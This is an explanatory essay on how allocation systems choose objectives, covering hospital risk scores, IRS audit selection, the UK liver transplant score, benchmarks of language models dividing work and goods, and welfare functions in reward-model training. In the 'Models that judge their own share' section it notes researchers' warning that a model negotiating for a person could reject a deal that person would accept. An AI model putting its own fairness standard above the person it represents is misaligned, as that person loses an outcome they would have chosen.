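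The case is now a standard warning in medical research, but it has not led to routine checks. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that conventional validation would have approved the software, since cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use. In 2024 *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reported that there was still no agreed quantitative method for testing whether deployed models worsen health disparities. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* describes how medical societies have been removing race from clinical formulas, but this reform addresses a different problem. An algorithm can understate Black patients' needs without using race, so hospitals still have to check what a risk score predicts.

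### When better data would help

The care-management software maximized a mismeasured total, meaning a number that doesn't track the quantity the system is supposed to maximize. A total can also be distribution-blind, meaning that it is accurate but ignores who gains and who loses. One test for telling these problems apart is to imagine that the system has perfect information about the quantity it is supposed to maximize. If the harm disappears, the total was mismeasured. If the harm remains, the system needs a different objective or a limit on what it may do.

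In the example of the two patients, perfect information about illness would get both of them into the program. But if the hospital had set up the program only to save money, the second patient could be left out even if the hospital predicted savings perfectly, because that patient's care costs less and there may be less to save. Which problem a system has therefore depends on what the system is for.

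### Who underpays tax and who gets audited

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used statistical models since the 1970s to predict which tax returns are wrong. Americans underpay their taxes by about $440 billion a year, and the agency can audit only a small fraction of returns. Its ordinary audits are poor evidence of who underpays, because the IRS chooses returns it already suspects.

*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by using about 72,000 audits of returns that the IRS picked at random from 2010 to 2014 and checked almost line by line. Underpayment became more common as income rose, and the average underpayment was largest in the top tenth. Yet after 2010 the IRS audited people with incomes of roughly $6,700 to $26,000 at a higher rate than people in any richer tenth.

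Black and colleagues describe this mismatch as a failure of vertical equity, which means treating people in different circumstances in appropriately different ways. Which differences in treatment are appropriate is a value judgment. Most work on fair algorithms deals instead with horizontal equity, or treating similar people alike. For audits, they mainly check whether the audit rate rises with income, as it would if the IRS knew exactly how much everyone owed and started with the largest amounts. They acknowledge that a full welfare analysis might support a different pattern.

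The IRS audits different taxpayers depending on the measure it ranks them by. Suppose taxpayer A is a business owner who has a 40% chance of owing another $20,000 and would cost $800 to audit. Taxpayer B is a low-paid worker who has a 90% chance of owing another $500 and would cost $20 to audit by mail.

| What the IRS ranks by | A | B | Audited first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the return is wrong | 40% | 90% | B |
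| Expected amount owed | $8,000 | $450 | A |
| Expected amount owed per dollar of audit cost | $10 | $22.50 | B |

### Predicting errors or predicting amounts

Black and colleagues trained models for both kinds of prediction and had each model select 0.644% of returns, or about 1.1 million a year. They also calculated what a planner with perfect information would find.

| Model | What it predicts | Unpaid tax found, $ billions | Audits that found no significant underpayment | Cost to the IRS, $ millions |
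|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear model, similar to the IRS's historical method | Chance of an error | 6.07 | 12.8% | 210 |
| Random forest | Chance of an error | 3.05 | 3.5% | 80 |
| Random forest | Amount owed | 10.22 | 23.3% | 500 |
| Perfect information | Amount owed | 29.40 | 0% | 330 |

The random forest that predicts errors is much better at its task than the simple model, but finds only half as much money. It mostly selects people in the lower-middle and middle of the income range, and nobody in the top fifth. Errors on high-income returns are harder to predict, so a model that selects returns with near-certain errors misses those with the most money at stake.

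When the researchers had the same kind of model predict the amount of unpaid tax instead of the chance of an error, the audit rate rose with income across almost the whole range, and the tax found more than tripled. If the aim is to recover unpaid tax, the chance of an error was therefore a poor measure of that total, and replacing it improved both revenue and vertical equity. But about 260,000 people a year would go through audits that found no significant underpayment, compared with about 39,000 under the model that predicts errors.

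Adding parity constraints to the error-predicting model worked much less well. Requiring equalized odds across income groups cut the tax found from $3.05 billion to $0.53 billion and still left the richest taxpayers with too few audits. Forbidding the audit rate to fall as income rises reduced the tax found by only $50 million, but the model still found less than a third as much tax as the model that predicts amounts.

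These experiments don't explain why the IRS was auditing so many low-income people. The simple linear model, which is closest to the agency's historical method, produced audit rates that mostly rose with income. Black and colleagues therefore suspect that other choices were responsible, such as automatic rules that flag returns and the low cost of audits by mail.

### Revenue per dollar of audit cost

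In another test, the researchers gave the planner a $125 million budget instead of a fixed number of audits. To find the most tax within that budget, a planner should start with the tax returns that yield the most per dollar spent. Audits in the top tenth of incomes cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits, so the planner chose almost only low-income taxpayers.

The planner is right about revenue. In the example, $800 pays for one audit of A, which brings in $8,000 on average, or for 40 audits of people like B, which bring in $18,000. Using the random forest that predicts amounts, Black and colleagues estimated that spending $125 million on audits would find $21.1 billion if taxpayers were ranked by return per dollar, and $2.2 billion if they were ranked by amount alone. Every model they tried led to a similar choice of taxpayers. The pattern comes mainly from differences in cost,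 so more accurate predictions would not remove it. Total revenue is a distribution-blind goal because it counts each dollar the same, whoever pays it.

The total also leaves out what audits cost taxpayers. All 40 people like B have to find documents and may have to wait for a refund they need for rent, though on average four of them owe nothing more. If an audit cost each taxpayer more than about $256 in time and trouble, and the planner subtracted these costs from revenue, auditing A would be the better choice, even if the planner gave a dollar the same weight for A and B.

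There are also reasons to doubt the $21.1 billion figure. The researchers took the cost of an audit from ordinary IRS work, much of it done by letter, and the amount owed from the far more thorough random audits. A letter about one item is unlikely to uncover everything that a line-by-line check would. The IRS also treats a failure to reply to a mail audit as an admission, so the revenue it records from these audits may include money that people didn't owe. In one analysis cited by Black and colleagues, up to 75% of mail audits of people who claimed a credit for low-paid workers ended against the taxpayer because the letter was undeliverable, nobody replied or the reply was insufficient.

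Black and colleagues suggest that a larger budget would let the IRS collect more and audit more fairly, because it could afford to examine complicated returns. Budget cuts did coincide with fewer audits of the rich. The audit rate for people earning $1 million to $5 million fell from about 8% in 2010 to 2.2% in 2016. But a planner that ranks audits by revenue per dollar spent would use extra money on complicated returns only after it ran out of audits that yield more per dollar. To audit more fairly, the agency would have to change its ranking as well as its budget.

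### Looking for the wrong kind of error

Several of the same researchers, working with others, then studied race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses data on about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for 2014. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers used names and neighborhoods to estimate each taxpayer's chance of being Black, and checked their method against records of self-reported race. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

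Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the earned income tax credit (EITC), which supplements low wages. The IRS selects these claimants for audit through a largely automatic process that doesn't use race. Elzayn and colleagues therefore simulated what would happen if the IRS audited the same number of claimants but pursued a different objective in selecting them.

| What the audits of EITC claimants look for | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
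|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Overclaimed credits, as predicted by a model | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Overclaimed credits, with perfect information | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| All unpaid tax, as predicted by a model | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| All unpaid tax, with perfect information | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The IRS's main program for auditing these claimants looked for overclaimed credits, and simulating that objective produces audit rates close to the actual ones. Black claimants more often claimed a child who didn't meet the legal requirements. One likely reason is that an unmarried person generally can't claim a partner's child, even when helping to support that child, and fewer Black Americans are married. The claimants who underpaid most had substantial business income but reported so little of it that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and they were disproportionately not Black.

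The racial gap depended on which kind of underpayment the audits looked for. The choice between predicting whether a return is wrong and predicting how much is owed mattered a lot for income, but it doesn't seem to explain the racial gap. Elzayn and colleagues tested this choice for overclaimed credits and found no evidence that it was a substantial cause.

The gap is about 2 percentage points, and it would still be about 1.1 points if the IRS knew exactly who had overclaimed credits. Errors in prediction may account for much of the difference. For example, the IRS checks claims against birth certificates, which are more likely to lack information about the father when the child is claimed by a Black taxpayer.

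Overclaimed credits are a mismeasured total if the purpose is to find unpaid tax. Audits chosen by the model that predicts all unpaid tax would find an average of $10,164 each, compared with $5,952 for the model that predicts overclaimed credits. But a government may separately want to stop improper payments from a benefit program. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*, the share of EITC money paid improperly rose from 24% in 2020 to 32% in 2022, although many of the errors were honest mistakes. Elzayn and colleagues reply that Congress doesn't require the IRS to put these errors ahead of other unpaid tax.

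Looking for all unpaid tax would make the audits more expensive, because the share of audited claimants with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%, and auditing a claimant with such income costs about $370, compared with $23 for one without. The extra tax found would still far exceed the extra cost, and taking costs into account when choosing returns would leave the racial pattern largely the same. The low cost of mail audits may therefore help explain why the IRS audits so many poor people, but it doesn't justify the racial gap among those who claim the credit.

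The simulations can't predict how taxpayers would respond to a new policy. If the IRS stopped looking for overclaimed credits, more people might overclaim them, and random audits from 2010 to 2014 show only the errors people made under the policy at the time.

The University of Chicago Law School's *Research From Jacob Goldin, Arun Ramesh, Colleagues Fuels Push* describes how the findings led Democratic lawmakers and academics to press the IRS for changes. In 2023 the IRS said it would study whether it could audit more business deductions by mail, which would make it cheaper to look for all unpaid tax. It is unclear whether the gap has narrowed as of 2026, because the agency keeps the details of its selection methods confidential and Elzayn and colleagues' estimates end with returns for 2018.

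### A liver score that counts only five years

In March 2018 the United Kingdom's transplant service began offering livers from brain-dead donors to patients across the whole country, ranked by a Transplant Benefit Score. The scheme aims to increase the years of life gained from transplants and reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, the score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor to predict how much longer the patient would live with the liver than without it. The service is thus targeting by treatment effect, and a mistake can be fatal.

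The score counts survival only up to five years. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) explains that the designers lacked longer-term data when they set up the scheme, and says that the limit understates the benefit to younger people.

Suppose an older patient would live one year without a transplant and 10 years with one, while a younger patient would live three years without one and 30 with one.

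| Years counted | Older patient's gain | Younger patient's gain | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 | Older |
| 10 | 9 | 7 | Older |
| 12 | 9 | 9 | Either |
| 20 | 9 | 17 | Younger |
| No limit | 9 | 27 | Younger |

The five-year limit leaves out 25 of the 27 years the younger patient would gain from a transplant. Both patients reach the limit if they get the liver, so their scores differ only because of how long each would live without it, and the score measures urgency rather than the benefit it was meant to measure.

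Researchers used data on 1,808 people assessed for a transplant in Edinburgh, together with synthetic data, to calculate the score's predictions. Patients aged 60 or older and patients aged 25 to 49 were equally ill by standard measures of liver disease.

| Median prediction | Aged 60 or older | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Days of survival without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Days of survival with a transplant, out of about 1,826 | 1,599 | 1,573 |
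| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

The model predicted almost the same survival after a liver transplant for a 30-year-old as for a 65-year-old, although the younger patient can usually expect to live many more years. Older patients scored nearly twice as high because the model predicted that they would die much sooner without a transplant. Some scored high enough to be likely to get an offer before they were ill enough to join the waiting list, while many younger patients had to become severely ill first. The American and Eurotransplant systems did not give priority by age in this way.

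Doctors and patients had noticed the problem too. AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* describes a patient who discovered it with an app that calculates the score. It also quotes Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, who told the *Financial Times* that for people under 45, "no matter how ill, it is impossible for you to score high enough" to get priority. That claim seems too strong given the Edinburgh figures, since a younger patient with very severe disease could score high enough.

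### What the score achieved

*The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that, before the scheme began, a simulation found that ranking by benefit would reduce deaths on the waiting list and maximize years of life. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* found that, in the scheme's first two years, waiting-list deaths fell and patients lived longer after joining the list, with no harm to survival after a transplant. Death rates on the list also became more equal across ages. Someone who thinks livers should go first to people about to die may regard the shift toward older patients as a success.

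Later results are less clear. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which covers the period to September 2025. The share has ranged from 6% to 12% since. One-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly.

Even the early improvement is hard to attribute to the score alone. The scheme also replaced regional offers with national ones at the same time, so sicker patients could have benefited just from having access to more livers. The pandemic then interrupted the scheme for several months in 2020, and the transplant service revised the score's formula in 2022. Comparing the years before and after 2018 mixes the effects of all these changes.

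The younger patient in the example could argue that an urgent case should go first only if there will be another liver later. If one arrives within three years, treating the older patient first can save both. But if newly listed older patients keep scoring higher, the younger patient may wait until it is too late, and a score that compares patients one liver at a time doesn't account for this. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped are a partial solution because hospitals choose who gets them. *NLOS*, a response from PSC Support, a charity for people with a liver disease that often begins in early adulthood, calls these livers "a lifeline."

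Removing the five-year limit would correct the measure of years gained, but it would also change who loses. The younger patient's gain would be three times the older patient's, so the younger patient would get the liver and the older patient would die within a year. More accurate predictions can't settle whether that is fair. The objective would still take no account of how the years gained are distributed among patients.

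The transplant service set up a review of the scheme, and its draft recommendations go beyond extending the limit. According to PSC Support, the revised score would be based on need, including quality of life, and would not use age as an unadjusted variable. Patients would be able to appeal, and doctors and patients would have a tool to calculate scores. The charity supports these changes but warns that the transplant service had left some previously agreed adjustments undone for more than five years. The service's medical director announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* (Manas, 2025) that the review was complete and that work to implement it would begin. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2026) still describes the benefit score as part of the current scheme.

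### Harms that ordinary records hide

People found each of these disparities by comparing the system's ranking with another measure of what mattered. The hospital had records of illness as well as bills, the IRS had random audits, and doctors could calculate the liver score for patients of different ages. Many organizations can't make such a comparison, so we can't tell from the known cases how often a badly chosen total does harm. These cases may also overrepresent gaps between large groups, which are easier to find than losses spread among people with nothing obvious in common.

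A system can produce records that seem to justify its choices. If the IRS audits mostly poor people, most of the errors it finds will be theirs, and a model trained only on those audits can learn little about what richer people owe. The agency's random audits are an exception, but they made up only about 2% of its audits for 2014.

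## Tests of language models asked to divide resources

Researchers can test a language model as a planner before anyone relies on it, instead of searching ordinary records for harm. They write a case in which they already know what each recipient would gain, then see how the model divides the resources. The results so far seem to conflict. Models concentrated work on a few recipients when they had to hand it out, but most favored equal shares when splitting money with another player, often more strongly than people do.

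### A mayor with twelve workers

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested 20 models in the role of a small town's mayor. The mayor is a planner like the language models that set taxes in simulated economies, but it assigns jobs instead. The 12 workers are smaller language models of very different ability, and the jobs are mathematics problems and questions that require several facts to answer. A worker earns a commission for each task, even if the answer is wrong. After a wrong answer, the mayor can reassign the task to another worker, up to a limit.

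There are 63 sequences of 50 tasks. Each sequence groups tasks that the same workers tend to get right, so the mayor always has to choose between using the best workers and spreading the work. The instructions say to "allocate work opportunities fairly and efficiently." After each assignment, the mayor sees every worker's record, the overall return so far and the Gini coefficient. The score is

(1 − Gini of tasks received) × (tasks solved / cost)

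Cost is the length of a worker's answers divided by its writing speed, so it roughly measures computing time. The first term is easier to understand as a number of workers. If k of the 12 workers share all the tasks equally, it equals k/12, so 0.25 corresponds to three workers doing all the tasks.

The researchers also tested four simple rules. The equal-shares rule gives each task to the worker who has had the fewest so far, the best-workers rule picks from the few with the highest return so far, and the top-half rule picks from the best six. The fourth assigns tasks at random.

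| Mayor | 1 − Gini | Return on cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-shares rule | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Best-workers rule | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (highest-scoring model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random assignment | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.53 | 48.2 | 24.2 |
| Grok 4 | 0.62 | 34.9 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5 High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Top-half rule | 0.53 | 34.3 | 17.0 |

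The scores differ slightly from the product of the other two columns, probably because the researchers averaged over the sequences.

### A preference for output or poor allocation

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models are strongly utilitarian by default, meaning they put the group's output ahead of equality. The table offers some support for this, since all 20 models divided the work less equally than random assignment did and earned a higher return.

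But a mayor who cared only about output could have earned a return of 122, and no model earned more than 69. The models gave up a lot of equality for very little output. Only five of the 20 models scored above random assignment, and none matched either the equal-shares rule or the best-workers rule.

Grok 4 did worse than the equal-shares rule on both equality and return, so favoring one over the other can't explain its choices. GPT-5 got a higher return than that rule, but still much less than it could have. A mayor who followed the best-workers rule for three quarters of the assignments and the equal-shares rule for the rest would divide the work about as unequally as GPT-5 did, but would get a return of about 80 instead of 44. This estimate assumes that workers solve a similar share of their assigned tasks under both rules.

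One cause of the poor returns is that some models relied too much on first impressions. The mayor starts with a table that lists the workers' test scores but not their costs. A capable but slow worker looks good in this table, even though they yield little per unit of cost. Grok 4's assignments correlated at 0.88 with the initial ratings but only 0.26 with the returns that workers earned. For DeepSeek-V3, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.76.

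Models also allocate badly when fairness isn't involved. *TRIAGE* (2026) gave them a fixed budget to divide among problems. When it held them to their plans and used only problems they had solved before, they did worse than the random benchmark in 66 of 71 cases. The inequality in the mayor test is therefore weak evidence of what the models value. All 20 models in that test date from 2025, and a more skilled model with the same values could get a very different score.

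Another problem is that the instructions call for fairness and efficiency without specifying how much of one to give up for the other. They also omit the scoring formula, so even a perfect allocator would have to guess the right balance.

### Shorter answers and threats of dismissal

The researchers then limited nine of the models to one short sentence of reasoning per assignment. The Gini coefficient rose in eight of them, which Shi and colleagues interpret as a shift toward output. Kimi K2's results fit that interpretation, since its Gini coefficient rose from 0.36 to 0.49 while its return rose from 48 to 59. But the return fell in four of the eight. Hunyuan-TurboS did worse on both measures with less reasoning, as its Gini coefficient rose from 0.55 to 0.74 and its return dropped from 69 to 47.

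Adding a sentence to the instructions could make the division more equal. In ten models, a warning that an unfair mayor risked dismissal raised the equality term by 0.08 on average and lowered the return by about 6. A promise that fairness would strengthen the mayor's position had a similar effect, while appeals to justice or shared values raised the equality term by only 0.02 to 0.03. Claude Sonnet 4 changed the most. With the warning, its equality term rose from 0.48 to 0.70, and its return fell from 72 to 53.

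None of these prompts led any model to divide the work as equally as random assignment. Lack of skill is a poor explanation, because equal division only requires giving the next task to whoever has had the fewest. The models evidently still gave some weight to output, which remained a goal in the original instructions. This result is better evidence for the researchers' claim than the scores are, although the models may also have been applying a standard of fairness that gives better workers more work.

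### Whether receiving a task makes a worker better off

The benchmark counts the tasks a worker receives as that worker's welfare. This is reasonable because workers earn a commission for each task they receive, but it makes "utilitarian" the wrong word for what the researchers measured. A utilitarian planner maximizes the sum of everyone's welfare. If welfare is the number of commissions, assigning a task adds the same amount to the total whoever receives it. But a failed task goes to another worker and pays a second commission, so a planner that maximized this total would favor workers who fail.

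The models may favor output per unit of cost, and the benchmark doesn't specify who receives the output. If the town shared the output equally, a weak worker could be better off with fewer tasks and a richer town. If workers earned no commission, each task would be a burden, and the busiest workers would be the ones with reason to complain. The workers also have no savings, needs or other income, so the test can't show whether a model would favor someone who is poor.

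The AI Economist's formula, equality times productivity, implied a weight for each worker because both terms measured the same coins. This score looks similar but implies no such weights, because one term counts tasks and the other measures output per unit of cost.

### Finding an equal division and choosing one

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) found a way to separate skill from preference. They gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ten problems from a 2007 study of people, and asked each model 100 times per problem for the fairest division. Each problem involves a few goods that can't be split and that people value differently. In an example Hosseini and Khanna designed themselves, person A values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and person B values them at 35, 40 and 25.

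| Aim | Division | A's value | B's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | A gets the first and third, B the second | 80 | 40 |
| Best result for the worse-off person | A gets the first, B the second and third | 45 | 65 |
| Equal values | A gets the third, B the first, nobody the second | 35 | 35 |

People often chose equality even when it was wasteful. In one of the ten problems, 33% of people proposed the only division that gave everyone the same value. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 tries, and the other models never did. The models more often proposed efficient divisions, or envy-free ones, in which nobody would rather have someone else's share.

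The result changed when the models only had to pick a division from a list. GPT-4o chose the equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it more than 70% of the time in four of them. These two models seem to have favored the equal division but failed to find it without the list. Their explanations support this, since models often handed out goods one by one to whoever valued them most and made errors in comparing values. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 still chose the equal division less than 2% of the time, so difficulty finding it doesn't explain their answers. The list may also have made the equal option stand out, and the answers depended on details such as the order of the goods.

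A model that doesn't choose as people do here isn't necessarily worse, since equality in the example leaves both A and B with less than they would get in the second row. But a user who asks for fairness should know which kind the model will deliver. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) found in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* that several models, when told to be fair, tended to raise collective welfare instead of spreading benefits equally. The most reliable way to get a particular kind of fairness was to state it as a mathematical objective and leave out the word "fairness," which could lead the model to apply a different interpretation.

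### Games with money

Tests with money suggest the opposite preference. In a dictator game, one player decides how to split a sum with another. *What Do LLMs Want?* reports that most models favored equal splits, and estimates a stronger aversion to inequality than experiments usually find in people. Hiding the social setting made the models keep more. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) found less agreement among ten models. Four were always more generous than people, two always less generous, and the other four varied with the amount at stake.

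These results don't contradict the mayor test. The total in a standard dictator game is fixed, so an equal split reduces the deciding player's share but not the total. A planner that maximized only the total would be indifferent between all splits. The game therefore measures generosity and gives little evidence of how much output a model would give up for equality.

### Models that judge their own share

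*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparison with people that includes a 2026 model. Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, answered the same 1,500 questions as 150 people. In each question, the participant is one of four pirates dividing ten items. In one case, the participant values the whole treasure at $236 and gets a trophy and a jacket together worth $73, which is more than a quarter of the total. The participant then has to say whether this share is acceptable.

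| What the participant sees | Shares accepted by people | Shares accepted by GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own items | 80% | 33% |
| Everyone's items | 86% | 19% |

The table covers shares that were roughly proportional. The more advanced models almost always accepted envy-free divisions and rarely accepted others, while people's answers varied much more. Models gave the same answer as the person in the same position between 55% and 67% of the time, and the more advanced models did not match people more often.

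The strictness persisted through most changes of wording, such as whether the participants were pirates, siblings or refugees, and whether they divided treasure or disaster relief. The type of question mattered more. People's acceptance rate was 73% when they were asked whether their share was acceptable, but 31% when they were asked whether to swap it for someone else's. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate was low in both cases, at 30% and 26%. All the models usually took swaps that helped both sides, while people did so less than half the time. Most models never made a swap that helped another pirate but left the model worse off.

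Models are similarly strict about how other people divide resources. In *Outraged AI* (2025), older models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 could pay to punish a player who split 30 units unfairly. People punished more as the split became more unequal, whereas the models' punishment jumped as soon as the split went from 15 and 15 to 16 and 14, then stayed about the same. This looks more like enforcing a limit on inequality than responding to the size of the gap.

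A strict limit can do harm when no division satisfies it. If two people want the same item and it can't be split, no way of giving it out is envy-free. Han and colleagues warn that a model negotiating for someone could reject a deal the person would have accepted. Their test concerns a participant's own share, though, and a model might apply a different standard when it divides things among strangers.

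### How many lives here equal one there

Other researchers estimate how a model trades one group's benefit against another's. They give it many pairs of outcomes, such as preventing a death in one region or in another, ask it to choose one from each pair, and find the utilities that best explain its choices. If saving two lives in one region has the same utility as saving one in another, the model in effect gives a life in the second region twice the weight. *Utility Engineering* (2025) used this method and found that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States.

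In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether such weights are stable. They collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models made these choices either in answer to a bare question or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For each pair among 50 outcomes, the researchers calculated the exchange rate in all five contexts. In the median pair, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times the lowest. The rate at which models exchanged money for lives varied by a factor of 1.89.

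Rewording had a much smaller effect. In a separate test of how one model ranked countries, changing the context significantly altered 37% of the comparisons, while paraphrasing altered 10%. A developer who checks only whether rewording changes the answers could miss most of the variation. The broad order of the outcomes was stable, with saving a life above receiving money and debt at the bottom. The largest shifts in exchange rates deserve less attention, because when an outcome's utility is near zero, a tiny change in it can multiply the ratio.

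Even a stable set of weights might not predict what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used some of seven models' choices to derive rankings that predicted 94% of the rest, but found a gap between these preferences and the models' behavior. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared 15 standard preference tests with three games about shared resources. The tests didn't consistently predict play in the games, but behavior in one game helped predict behavior in the others. Simulated hospital budgets are therefore probably a better test of how a model will divide a hospital's budget than questions about whose life it values more.

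### Welfare functions in training

Instead of measuring a model's weights afterward, a developer could try to set them in training. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns a score that predicts their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula is

chance of preferring X to Y = e^(score of X) / (e^(score of X) + e^(score of Y))

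If 70% of people prefer X and 30% prefer Y, X scores about 0.85 higher than Y. A model that only maximizes the score will always answer X, so the 30% never get the answer they prefer.

In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) suggest borrowing social welfare functions from economics to balance groups against each other. They deliberately leave out the technical details. One way would be to learn a separate score for each group and train the model to maximize either the product of the scores (Nash welfare) or the lowest score.

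| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Y | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
| X, with 10 added for group 2 | 4 | 11 | 15 | 44 | 4 |
| Y, with 10 added for group 2 | 2.5 | 12 | 14.5 | 30 | 2.5 |

In the first two rows, the sum favors X, while the product and the lowest score favor Y. But the formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to all of group 2's scores fits the comparisons equally well. With that change, all three rules favor X. To use either of the egalitarian rules, the developer has to decide what counts as zero for each group, which the comparisons can't determine.

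The plain sum avoids that problem but gives more weight to a group whose members agree more or choose more consistently. The difference in scores is about 1 if 73% of a group prefer X, and about 2 if 88% do.

The developer also has to pick a welfare function. Pardeshi and colleagues use a family of functions for allocation with a weight for each person and a parameter that gives Nash welfare at 0 and the plain sum at 1. Doubling everyone's outcome doubles welfare in this family. In another family, named after Kolm, adding one unit to everyone's outcome adds one unit to welfare, so the ranking of answers wouldn't change if the developer moved the zero for all groups together, though it could if the developer moved it for only one group.

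### Who chooses the weights

Critics can object that this lets the developer choose the weights. One reply is that a model trained without a welfare function also has implicit weights, which nobody chose openly and which are hard to inspect. Writing the weights down at least lets people dispute them. This is a fair point, but a single developer's weights could still end up in thousands of allocations. Han and colleagues similarly worry that many systems with the same rule may refuse the same allocations everywhere.

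Training on people's judgments doesn't yet avoid the problem. Han and colleagues trained two small models on their human data. One mostly learned to give the most common answer, which again leaves out the minority's views, and the other became much less accurate on questions about swapping. The data may have been too limited.

Another option is to let whoever uses the model set the weights by stating the objective in the prompt, as Cookson and colleagues recommend. A hospital and a food bank could then choose different weights, but either could choose badly, and the mayor test suggests that one added sentence can change a division considerably. Stanczak and colleagues compare a training reward to an incomplete contract, which can't specify in advance what to do in every situation, and an objective in a prompt has the same limitation.

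The question is becoming practical in humanitarian aid. The United Nations' 2026 overview counts 239 million people in need, and its most tightly prioritized plan covers 87 million. *AllotNet* (2026) argues that a coded rule for choosing whom to help should draw on the views of many cultures, not just its programmer's, and that a person should make the final judgment. Its model is small enough for people to read, but so far the researchers have validated it only on a synthetic population whose answers they fixed in advance. Combining real judgments would also require choosing weights, because counting every culture equally can produce a different rule from counting every person equally.
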